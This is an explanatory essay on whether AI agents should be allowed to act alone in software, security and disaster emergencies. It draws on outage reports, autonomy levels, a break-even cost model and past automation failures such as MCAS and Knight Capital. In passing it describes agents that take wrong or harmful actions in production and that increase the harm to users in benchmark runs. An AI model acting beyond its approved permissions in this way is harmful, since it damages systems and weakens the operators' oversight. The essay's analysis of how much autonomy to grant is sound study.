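# Should AI agents be trusted to act in emergencies and incident response?

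## What does it mean for an AI agent to act in an emergency?

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Incident response is the organised handling of unplanned events that harm or threaten a service, a network or people, such as a website outage, a break-in to a company's computers, or a fire moving towards houses. Some software companies have begun to give agents part of this work. Agents can respond at any hour, and if their operators allow it, they can change production, the live system that users depend on. It is hard to say in general whether operators should allow this, because "acting" in an emergency covers many tasks, from noticing the problem to confirming that it has gone.

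### One alarm at night

At 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs lost their connection to DynamoDB, a database that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs for its customers in northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the fault was in the software that maintains the database's entries in DNS, the internet's directory of names and numerical addresses. One copy of an updating program, running unusually late, overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. A second copy then ran its routine clean-up and deleted the old list, which was now in use. This left the database's name with no addresses, and the software could not undo the deletion.

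Detection was the easy part, since every new connection failed at once, and AWS brought in its engineers immediately. When a failure is less obvious, the first sign may be a bare automatic message to the person on call, who is responsible for responding to alarms. Agents can already improve on that message. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google system that intercepts an alert and spends about two minutes collecting logs, recent changes and similar past incidents before a person sees it. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the profession of keeping large software services running.) Another Google system sorts customers' complaints on social media and in support tickets, and catches outages that the usual measurements miss.

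By 12:38 AM, after fifty minutes, the engineers had traced the outage to the missing addresses. An agent in their place could pursue several explanations at once and test each against the logs. Malesevic and Heiser, in a shorter piece also titled *AI in SRE*, add that Google's agents use maps of which systems depend on which. Such maps would help in a case like this one, where a single broken directory entry caused problems in many other services.

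The AWS engineers then had to choose what to do. They began with temporary measures, which by 1:15 AM had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools that the rest of the recovery needed. An agent would face the same choice, and could test its options in a dry run, a simulated execution that shows what a command would change. After choosing, someone has to issue the commands. The engineers had restored all the addresses by 2:25 AM. An agent can issue such commands on its own, or it can prepare them and wait for a person to approve.

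Checking whether a fix worked can take time. Customers' computers had stored the old, empty answer, so connections came back gradually between 2:25 and 2:40 AM, as the stored records expired. A responder who still saw errors at 2:26 might have wrongly concluded that the fix had failed. Google's incident agent waits for a set period after it acts and starts a new investigation if the alarm has not cleared.

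Full recovery took until 2:20 the next afternoon because the failure had spread to the system that starts customers' virtual computers, and from there to other systems. During a response that long, people hand work over to one another and customers want news. Malesevic and Heiser list writing handover notes, customer messages and first drafts of the postmortem (the written account of what went wrong) among the jobs for Google's agents.

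### Stopping the harm and removing the cause

Restoring the addresses was a mitigation, an action that stops or reduces harm whether or not the cause remains. The flaw that had erased the addresses was still there. AWS then switched off the updating software worldwide and promised to fix the flaw before switching the software back on. Fixing the flaw is a repair, an action that removes the cause so that the problem does not return.

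Moving traffic is the standard example. If new code at one of a company's sites starts producing errors, engineers can send users' requests to the other sites, often within minutes. Users then stop seeing errors, but someone still has to find the mistake, correct it, test the correction and release it. OpenAI (2026) reports that when a region of its infrastructure failed on 19 July 2026, automatic rerouting did not move enough traffic. Engineers began moving it by hand 38 minutes into the outage, and service was back 19 minutes later. In a second outage four days later, OpenAI began moving traffic away at 8:49 AM, about an hour after the errors started, while its infrastructure provider took until about 11:26 to reverse the network change that had caused them (OpenAI, 2026).

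Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter from its handbook for reliability engineers, sets a fixed order: assess the impact, mitigate it, look for the cause, and then fix the cause. In one of its cases, from 2017, a team stopped after mitigating the impact. A bug had made Google's home speakers fetch voice-recognition files 50 times more often than expected, which overran a limit on the servers. The team stopped the harm to users three times, in part by raising the limit, but the harm kept coming back until they found the bug.

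The distinction matters for agents because a mitigation requires less understanding than a repair. In *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) argues that teams should judge themselves by how quickly they stop the harm (time to mitigate) and should prepare a few broad measures in advance, such as moving traffic, adding capacity or returning a system to an earlier version or setting (rollback). Responders can use these without fully understanding the outage, and nobody has to wake an expert at 2 AM if the measure will hold until morning. A team can also practise these few actions, whereas a repair is usually new each time. If people hand over anything to an agent, these actions are the obvious ones to start with.

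Moving traffic away from a failing site, which engineers call draining it, is not safe by default. Mace points out that draining achieves little if a bad release caused the failure and the next site is due to receive the same release half an hour later. During the speaker outage, draining one group of machines pushed the errors into others. A person or an agent therefore has to know at least what kind of failure it is before draining a site.

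### Three settings, and the person in charge

Agents can act most directly in software outages, because nearly every remedy is a command. Security incidents also involve an attacker, and the equivalent of mitigation is containment, which cuts off the attacker's access, for instance by isolating a computer or disabling an account. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, advises organisations to consider letting software contain some threats automatically, but also to let staff choose containment measures by hand. One reason to want a person's judgement is that responders sometimes delay containment to learn more, accepting the risk that the attacker will get further in.

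Disasters such as fires, floods and earthquakes are different because the remedies are mostly physical. An agent can recommend sending a fire engine, or give the order itself if it has access to the dispatch system, but a crew still has to drive there.

All three settings have an incident commander. Firefighters created the Incident Command System in 1968 to manage wildfires, and software companies later copied it. FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, treats it as a standard on-scene structure for all kinds of hazards. According to FEMA's *Implementing Authorities*, the commander sets the objectives first, then the strategies, resources and organisation that follow from them. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, describes Google's version, in which the commander coordinates while an operations lead works on stopping the harm and a communications lead keeps everyone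 informed. An agent that reroutes traffic is doing part of the operations lead's job. Deciding whose harm to stop first is the commander's job, and an agent that reroutes traffic well should not necessarily be trusted with that decision.

### What makes emergencies hard

Emergency conditions are often out of distribution, meaning unlike the cases a system was trained or tested on. The AWS outage became more unusual after engineers had solved its first problem. When the database came back, the software that manages the physical servers tried to re-register all of them, which took so long that registrations expired before it could finish, creating more work. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Its engineers tried several measures before limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines at 4:14 AM. Google's incident agent relies partly on examples of how experts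 investigated similar incidents, and this incident had no close match. An agent that confidently applies the nearest runbook (written or scripted instructions for a known kind of incident) is more worrying than one that gives up.

Emergencies also strain human oversight. When Google's service for creating clusters of computers failed in Europe for 6 hours and 40 minutes, 41 people wrote 26,000 words in the chat channel, and as many as four task forces worked at once. An agent's request for approval would have been one more message in that channel. Great Circle's *Area Command* (2026) describes the same strain in a disaster where a gas fire threatens an apartment complex, new fires break out in a residential neighbourhood, and three incidents need ambulances. Each incident commander rightly attends to one scene, so somebody above them has to divide the engines. Security teams face this strain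 all the time. Nelson and colleagues recommend software that filters events down to a number people can look at, which means the overseer sees only what a machine has selected.

Finally, some actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects at all, or not in time to matter. On 20 February 2026 a change at Cloudflare, a large network company, began withdrawing blocks of customers' internet addresses from its network. By the time engineers reverted the change, about 1,100 blocks were gone. The company had to restore every configuration to end the incident, and it could not give customers back the hours of service they had lost (Cloudflare, 2026). The same command can also be harmless on one machine and destructive on another. After lightning struck the power grid near a Google data centre in Belgium in 2015, some machines needed a restart. Some of these also held customers'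 virtual computers that were still healthy, and a restart would have wiped those out, so the responders moved them first.

Waiting can also cause irreversible damage. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* recommends considering a complete freeze of a system when a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, because the damage grows the longer the system keeps running.

### Five levels of autonomy

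Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade agents by autonomy level, based on which steps of a response they may take without a person. Automation does the monitoring at every level in their table, and the levels differ in how they divide the other steps between people and automation.

| Level | Investigates | Approves | Carries out | Directs a response of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
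| L1, assisted | Agent | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Agent | Person | Agent | Person |
| L3, high | Agent | Agent | Agent | Person |
| L4, full | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Moving from L0 to L1 requires little more than working tools that people use. At L2 the agent carries out a plan only after a person approves it, so Google wants confidence in the agent's proposals and a safe way to execute them. At L3 the agent can act without approval in specific, well-defined situations. Google calls this step critical and asks for proof of high precision, along with technical safeguards in proportion to the risk. At L4 the agent can handle incidents that no simple set of instructions covers. It devises a sequence of actions, watches their effects, reverses those that make things worse and continues until the system is stable.

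An agent can work at different levels of autonomy in different situations. Google's agent works at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents, and Google's safety gate can send an L3 request back to a person when conditions look abnormal. The level needs to vary because an action's blast radius (how much of a system or how many people it could harm if wrong) changes with circumstances. For example, draining a site may be low-risk on an ordinary afternoon but high-risk when the region is at peak load.

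### Four permissions instead of one "trust"

Whether an AI agent should be trusted in an emergency may depend on what it is allowed to do: observe, recommend, take listed actions, or choose actions freely. L1 and L2 both fall under recommending, since nothing changes in production until a person agrees. L3 corresponds roughly to taking listed actions and L4 to choosing freely. An organisation can sensibly grant one of these permissions and refuse the next.

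Permission to observe is the easiest to grant, provided the agent only reads data. Some diagnostic tests change the system they examine. Google's troubleshooting guide gives the example of detailed logging, which can make a slow service slower.

A recommendation can do harm even when a person makes the decision. In the speaker outage, a developer spotted the odd traffic early and halted the new release. A colleague then linked the traffic to a different, known bug. The explanation seemed good enough, so the release resumed, and less than two weeks later users were losing half their requests. People made that mistake on their own, but an agent with a fluent but wrong diagnosis could mislead a tired team in the same way.

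If an agent can only take actions from a list, people can test each action in advance, limit what it can affect, and prepare a way to undo it. The main remaining danger is that the agent takes a sound action at the wrong time or for the wrong kind of failure. An agent would need freedom to choose its own actions to work alone on an incident like the collapse of AWS's server manager, where the engineers had no procedure and had to find one by trial and error. Nobody will have tested those actions or prepared a way to undo them, and the agent's record on ordinary incidents is least useful for predicting what it will do in such cases.

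## When is it better to act at once than to wait for a person?

An agent that acts before anyone is awake may shorten an outage, or it may make the outage worse and give the person on call a second problem to fix. Whether it should act or wait depends on how fast the harm grows, how soon a person could stop it, how often the agent is right, and how much harm its mistakes do. A simple model combines these quantities.

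### The break-even success rate

Suppose harm accrues at h dollars a minute and a person would stop it after T_H minutes. If the agent waits, the total harm is h·T_H. If the agent acts first, it succeeds with probability p and stops the harm after t_A minutes, for a total of h·t_A. With probability 1 − p it fails, does extra damage W, and delays the person by r minutes, because taking over from a failed agent takes time. The total is then h·(T_H + r) + W.

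Acting first has the lower expected cost when

p·h·t_A + (1 − p)·[h·(T_H + r) + W] < h·T_H

which rearranges to

**p·h·(T_H − t_A) > (1 − p)·(W + h·r)**

On the left is the harm that a success avoids, and on the right the harm that a failure adds, each multiplied by its probability. The two sides are equal at the break-even success rate:

p = (W + h·r) / [W + h·r + h·(T_H − t_A)]

Suppose a person could fix an outage in 40 minutes and an agent could fix it in 5, but a failed attempt by the agent would delay the person by 20 minutes.

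| Harm per minute (h) | Damage from a failed action (W) | Saved by a success | Added by a failure | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | $35,000 | $20,000 | 36% |
| $1,000 | $500,000 | $35,000 | $520,000 | 94% |
| $20,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 | $900,000 | 56% |

In the first row, an agent can be wrong more often than right and still be worth using, because a success saves 35 minutes and a failure wastes only 20. The cost of the outage makes no difference, since h cancels out when W is zero. In the second row, a failed action also does $500,000 of damage, perhaps by deleting data, so the agent has to be right about 15 times in 16. This is by far the largest change in the table, so the damage an action could do deserves more attention than the agent's speed.

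The third row has the same possible damage, half a million dollars, in a much costlier outage. That equals 500 minutes of the cheaper outage but only 25 minutes of the expensive one, so the risk is easier to justify. However costly the outage becomes, though, the break-even rate never falls below 36%, because a failure also delays the person, and each minute of delay costs more.

Estimating W takes judgement. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network and computer operations, describes the danger as a "wrong change at the wrong time", so W, like the blast radius, depends on the circumstances. People also disagree about which actions need permission. Three computer science students labelled 156 everyday scenarios for *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether agents ask before acting. Their agreement on whether the agent should go ahead without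 asking was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some published rules leave out the cost of delay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent call a person whenever its chance of success is below a fixed threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget. An agent following that rule would wait just as readily if delay cost $20,000 a minute as if it cost $1,000. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a more flexible approach that matches human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

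### Human error, false alarms and slower agents

The model is biased towards people because it assumes that the person always succeeds. MITRE, a US research organisation, describes how operators make mistakes in detecting, identifying and correcting failures, especially when they have poor information. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a fairer rule for comparing how well humans and machines detect failures, which counts the misses and false alarms of both.

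Accounting for human error in the example helps the agent somewhat. *Incident-Arena* (2026) cites a test in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, against 17.9% for the best automated system. Suppose, generously to the agent, that each of the other 6.6% of human attempts did $500,000 of damage. Waiting would then add an expected cost of $33,000, and the break-even rate in the second row would fall from 94% to 88%. An agent with a success rate close to 17.9% would still be far below that.

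The model also assumes that the emergency is real. If the alarm is false, there is no harm to stop, and a risky action can only do damage. Sheridan and Parasuraman therefore include the prior probability that something has failed.

Five minutes is a little optimistic for the agent, too. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated failures in live systems, and the three strongest took between 6 and 13 minutes on average to mitigate them. If the agent takes 13 minutes, the break-even rate in the first row rises from 36% to 43%.

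### Why routine success rates overstate emergency success rates

The success rate p is the hardest input to estimate. An organisation can base its estimate only on past incidents or tests, and most of these are routine. Emergencies are a biased sample of incidents, because ordinary defences have already dealt with the easy ones. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's engineers had to move traffic by hand because automatic rerouting had not moved enough.

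An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of every 100 incidents, 90 are familiar and an agent fixes 90% of them, while 10 are unfamiliar and it fixes 30%. Its overall success rate is 84%. Now suppose that restarts, rerouting and scripts stop 85 of the familiar incidents and 2 of the unfamiliar ones before anyone calls the agent. Of the 13 that remain, 8 are unfamiliar, so the agent's expected success rate falls to 53%. That is below the 56% needed in the expensive outage, even though the agent is no worse at fixing either kind of incident.

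Similarly, the wildfires that outgrow the first crews are disproportionately the difficult ones. *Assessing the suppression difficulty of wildland fires for initial attack response* simulated 26,907 California ignitions, compared the results with real fire sizes, and found that the odds of early control were 90% lower for the hardest class of fire. A crew's record on all fires is therefore a poor guide to the fires that outgrow the first response.

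Clark and colleagues tested three AI agents on failures in software systems, using 34 problems from older tests and 13 of new kinds, including hardware faults and failures that sustain themselves after the original trigger has gone. The agents were Stratus, which was built for reliability work, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Between the older problems and the new ones, the share of runs in which the agent both diagnosed and mitigated the failure fell from 64% to 18% for Stratus, from 61% to 28% for Claude Code and from 58% to 15% for Codex.

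Those figures are too strict a test for the inequality, which requires only that the harm stop. The success rate for mitigation alone fell from 83% on familiar problems to 59% on new ones for Stratus, and from 67% to 41% for Codex, but rose from 72% to 74% for Claude Code. The researchers then added brief, unrelated disturbances, which are common in real emergencies. Stratus and Codex mitigated only 31% and 28% of the new kinds of failure, below the rate that the example requires even for a harmless action, while Claude Code mitigated 77%. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 13 new problems and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Claude Code's results are also a reason not to assume that every agent does worse on new problems. But nobody could have predicted from the familiar problems which agents would.

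The agents' mistakes look like those one would expect in unfamiliar situations. All of the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure to fix. When a disk intermittently failed to return data, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's code in every run and never proposed checking the disk.

Emergencies can also overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated service with about six faults active at a time and compared the harm to users with that in a run where nobody acted. Four methods increased the harm by 24% to 50% when they ran on Kimi K2.5, a low-cost model, but reduced it by 6% to 23% on GPT-5.6 Luna, another low-cost model. One agent handled 17% of faults from start to finish in runs with five faults, 7% with ten and none with about sixty, although the shorter runs also differed in other ways.

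But incidents that are hard for agents are usually hard for people too, and a longer wait for a person makes it more worthwhile for the agent to try. The AWS engineers needed 157 minutes to restore the database's addresses in October 2025. Using 157 minutes instead of 40 in the second row lowers the break-even success rate from 94% to 77%. Unfamiliar emergencies therefore lower both the agent's success rate and the rate it needs to break even, and which falls further has to be measured case by case.

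The success rate can also change during a single incident. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory analysis of records of AI agents at work, in which earlier errors helped to predict later ones. One plausible reason is that an agent's false claim stays in its working record and misleads it at the next step. An agent that has just failed should therefore not get a second attempt based on its original success rate. A second attempt can also save less time. If it would finish at minute 35, five minutes before the person, the break-even rate for a harmless action is 80% instead of 36%.

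### Harm that speeds up

Many emergencies get worse faster as they go on. In a NIST study of house fires, a "fast fire" is one whose heat output grows with the square of time and reaches one megawatt after 150 seconds. A burning armchair gives off about that much heat at its peak. By the same formula, the fire reaches two megawatts only about a minute later, which in NIST's experiments was nearly enough for flashover, when everything in the room catches fire.

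In this model, accelerating harm can weaken the case for acting at once, because a failed attempt delays the person during the minutes when harm grows fastest. Suppose total harm grows with the square of time. Stopping it at minute 5 instead of minute 40 saves 40² − 5² = 1,575 units of harm, while a failure that delays the person from minute 40 to minute 60 adds 60² − 40² = 2,000 units. Even with W at zero, the break-even rate rises from 36% to 56%. Acceleration clearly favours acting only if a failed attempt does not delay the person, for instance because the agent works while the person is still on the way.

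### The value of keeping options open

An agent can also wait for more information before deciding whether to act or leave the matter to a person. When an action is irreversible, there may be a good reason to wait even if acting now looks better on average, because what the agent learns could change the decision.

Two papers from 1974 established that uncertainty is a reason to delay irreversible decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considered development that nobody can reverse, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considered a ring road through the forests around Paris. Henry showed that planners who replace the uncertain future value of a forest with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. If they leave the forest standing, they can still cut it down next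 year, once its value is clearer, but they cannot restore it after felling it.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in two periods. The option value is the difference between choosing after the uncertainty clears and choosing before:

option value = E[max(act, do not act)] − max(E[act], E[do not act])

Here E is the average over the possible outcomes. The difference is never negative, because someone who knows the outcome can always do at least as well as someone who has to guess.

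Suppose a database appears to be corrupting customers' orders. An agent can restore last night's backup, but this permanently erases today's orders. There is a 60% chance that the corruption is real, in which case restoring saves $500,000, and a 40% chance that only the display is faulty, in which case restoring destroys orders worth $600,000. Restoring at once is worth 0.6 × $500,000 − 0.4 × $600,000, or $60,000 on average, so it is better than doing nothing. But if a ten-minute comparison with a second copy would show whether the corruption is real, the agent could restore only when it is, which is worth 0.6 × $500,000, or $300,000 on average. The difference, $240,000, is the option value of waiting. At $1,000 a minute, the delay costs only $10,000, so the agent should run the comparison first.

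*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that one should commit only when waiting costs more than the expected value of the information gained. In the database example, that is the case when waiting costs more than $24,000 a minute.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the choice stays open during the wait and the wait brings information. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* says that if ignorance cannot be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". Waiting for a person does not always bring information. The agent can compare the two copies itself, so a tired engineer looking at the same screen may add nothing, but an engineer who remembers that a colleague changed the display code that afternoon adds a great deal.

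Economists have argued about how widely the result applies. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, note that the 1974 proofs cover all-or-nothing choices and simple, linear benefits, and that later writers doubted whether the result holds widely when a decision is a matter of degree. They argue that it does hold widely for such decisions. The dispute matters little for restoring a backup, which is all or nothing. It matters more for actions that an agent can take by degrees, such as moving a tenth of the traffic.

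### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Waiting can be irreversible too. A fire that one crew could have put out at a single house may spread to the whole street while a commander studies the map. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. A rule against irreversible actions therefore gives little guidance when doing nothing also destroys something.

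Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs two kinds of irreversibility against each other. A government can spend $2 billion now to end a source of pollution, or wait ten years to learn how harmful the pollution is. Waiting keeps open the option of not spending the money, which can't be recovered, but it also adds pollution that lingers. In his example, acting now gives up $1.330 billion in expected savings and avoids $1.243 billion in expected damage, so waiting is slightly better. If the pollution fades at 1% a year instead of 2%, the avoided damage rises to $1.492 billion and the government should act at once.

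In Pindyck's model, doubt about the harm also favours waiting. When he widened the range of possible damage but kept the average the same, so that the pollution might turn out to be harmless, waiting became the better choice again, even with the slower-fading pollution. An agent facing an alarm that may well be false is in a similar position.

Sometimes a third, reversible action avoids the dilemma. In the database example, the agent could freeze the system, as Google's troubleshooting guide suggests for such bugs, and lift the freeze if the comparison shows that the orders are sound. Customers cannot place orders in the meantime, but the possible damage is far below $500,000, which brings the break-even rate down towards the 36% of the first row. Similarly, a dispatcher can send a fire engine to a doubtful alarm and call it back, though the engine is unavailable for other fires until it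 returns.

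## What happened when earlier automation acted in emergencies?

AI agents have not been used in emergencies long enough to show how they behave in rare disasters. Older automation has acted in reactors, aircraft, stock trading and data centres for decades, and investigators have reconstructed some of its worst failures second by second. In three of the seven cases here, people rely on automation to act, or to tell them how to act, when there is no time to think. In the other four, automation caused a crisis or made one worse.

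### One action that is nearly always safe

A nuclear reactor's trip system stops the chain reaction when a measurement leaves its permitted range. Its sensors track quantities such as coolant pressure, coolant temperature and the flow of neutrons, which indicates how much power the core is producing. Designers usually give each quantity three or four separate sensors and require two of them to agree, so a single broken sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. The system's only action is to insert neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the rods up and a trip cuts the current. The rods then fall within a few seconds, as they would if the magnets lost power for any other reason.

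Operators can see the readings and trip the reactor themselves at any time, but they cannot easily stop a trip that has begun. This makes sense because an unnecessary trip does little harm beyond lost electricity, whereas a missed one could damage the core. In the break-even model, W (the damage from a failed action) is small, so the system can act on modest evidence. The same reasoning applies to earthquake warning systems that brake trains.

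The automatic trip can fail. On 25 February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, an automatic signal failed to open the two circuit breakers that should have cut the current. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. This worked because the manual command also used a second mechanism inside the breakers.

An automatic trip is a very dependable way to stop a reactor's chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat, and other systems and people have to handle the rest of the emergency. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor tripped within seconds and emergency pumps started automatically. But a valve had stuck open, operators misread the water level and cut back the pumps, and about half the core melted. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the three running reactors tripped when the earthquake struck, but their cores melted after the tsunami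 disabled the power supply for cooling.

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also takes only one action. It protects pilots who are about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, for example because they fainted in a hard turn. *Auto GCAS*, published by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, cites US Air Force figures that such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

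A ground collision avoidance system does not ask the pilot before it acts. The FAA VAIL Project's *Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design* points out that whatever led to the danger is probably still affecting the pilot. The project builds open-source versions of these systems, and its *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* lists the design priorities. The system must first do no harm, then not interfere with normal flying, and only then avoid the ground. It switches itself off if it cannot verify the readings that show which way up the aircraft is.

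The right default when sensor readings are uncertain depends on what the action would do if they were wrong. A reactor trips, because inserting control rods is safe even if the alarm is false. Auto GCAS, which steers aircraft away from ground collisions, does nothing, because a pull-up based on a wrong reading could fly the aircraft into the ground.

Pilots wanted final authority, so the first test version let them override the system at any time. According to a record kept by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, overriding it for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. Engineers therefore locked the pilot's roll and yaw controls during the manoeuvre to protect it from confused or accidental movements. Pilots can still choose to pull up harder or switch the system off with a paddle on the control stick.

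Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. One of the pilots was a student in Arizona who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre and came round as the aircraft was levelling its wings. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli arm cited at least as many pilots and aircraft saved when he announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. This record followed nearly thirty years of development. In a test programme that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command.

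### Two instructions at once

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners gives instructions and leaves the flying to the pilots. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time left until their closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew when 48 seconds remain and issues an instruction when 35 remain. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The designers expected each crew to respond within five seconds, without consulting air traffic control.

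On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the automated collision avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the conflict, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. TCAS can reverse an instruction, but this time it only strengthened the two it had given. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, and all 71 people died.

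The controller had worse information than TCAS. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, describes him working alone at two screens while technicians serviced the equipment. He did not know that their work had disabled the visual collision warning, which would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the crash. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him, but the lines were down. He did not hear the Boeing's crew report that they were following TCAS.

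The pilots' rules also conflicted. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above those of TCAS, while the Boeing's crew had clear orders to follow TCAS. Yet the BFU argued, in a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, that the system allows pilots only one response to an instruction, which is to follow it. The aircraft would very probably have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS, and the controller's order might also have separated them if both had ignored it and the Boeing had stayed level. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. An incident team could create the same danger if some engineers followed an agent's plan while others followed the commander's.

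In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had nearly collided in almost identical circumstances, as the pilot Albright recounts in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. International rules at the time did not state whether TCAS or the controller took priority when their instructions conflicted. They now require pilots to follow TCAS.

### When the sensors are wrong

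The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX had almost as narrow a task as Auto GCAS. Boeing added it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. When the nose pointed too steeply into the airflow during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If the pilots corrected the movement with a switch on the control column, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch, and it could repeat this any number of times.

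On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. The emergency began when MCAS, an automated flight-control function, responded to that reading by pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

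The pilots could see a wheel beside them turning as the tail moved, and two switches would have cut the power that moved the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals, and the false reading had also set off several alarms. Boeing's safety tests had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to an unwanted activation, without simulating all those alarms. The previous evening, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely.

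An Ethiopian Airlines crew knew about the switches and used them to cut the power on 10 March 2019. But the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand and bring the nose back up. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The override worked only if the crew used it early enough. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

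On Air France Flight 447, the automation stopped acting when its readings became unreliable. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, the loss of lift when the wings meet the air too steeply. The captain had just left the cockpit to two copilots. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people died within four and a half minutes, according to AeroSafety World (2012). AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators, who blamed "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

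The copilots had full manual control throughout, so they had nothing to override, but they struggled to work out what the aircraft was doing. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds. As the aircraft slowed further, the software rejected the speed readings as impossibly low and silenced the warning. When a copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The investigators, quoted in Flying magazine, described the crew as "completely surprised" and wrote of "the total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

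Auto GCAS also switches itself off when its sensor data is unreliable, but the pilot is already flying when it does. The copilots of Flight 447 had been monitoring the autopilot and suddenly had to take over at high altitude, at night, with unreliable airspeed readings. Switching off is therefore safe only if somebody is ready to take over. Researchers have studied the problem of handing control back to people at length.

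### Remedies that spread the damage

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator, a technician had installed new code on seven of the company's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the marker that switched the old code on.

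When trading opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. The old code had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 engineers moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the code. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete, but nothing passed this on to the server. The software made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders.

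Knight's staff had received 97 automatic emails about the error before trading began, but the emails were not designed as alarms and staff generally did not read such messages. Senior staff could see large positions building up in one account on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Exceeding the limit did not stop the trading. Knight also had no procedure for halting the software when it malfunctioned.

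While millions of orders were still going out, the responders removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This increased the losses, because it put the dangerous old code back into use on those servers, and the incoming orders still carried the marker that set it off there too. Rollback is one of the broad measures that Mace recommends, and it looked sensible here because the trouble had started with a new release. Disconnecting the software from the market would have stopped the losses whichever version was at fault. Customers would have had to wait for their trades, but Knight was losing around $10 million a minute.

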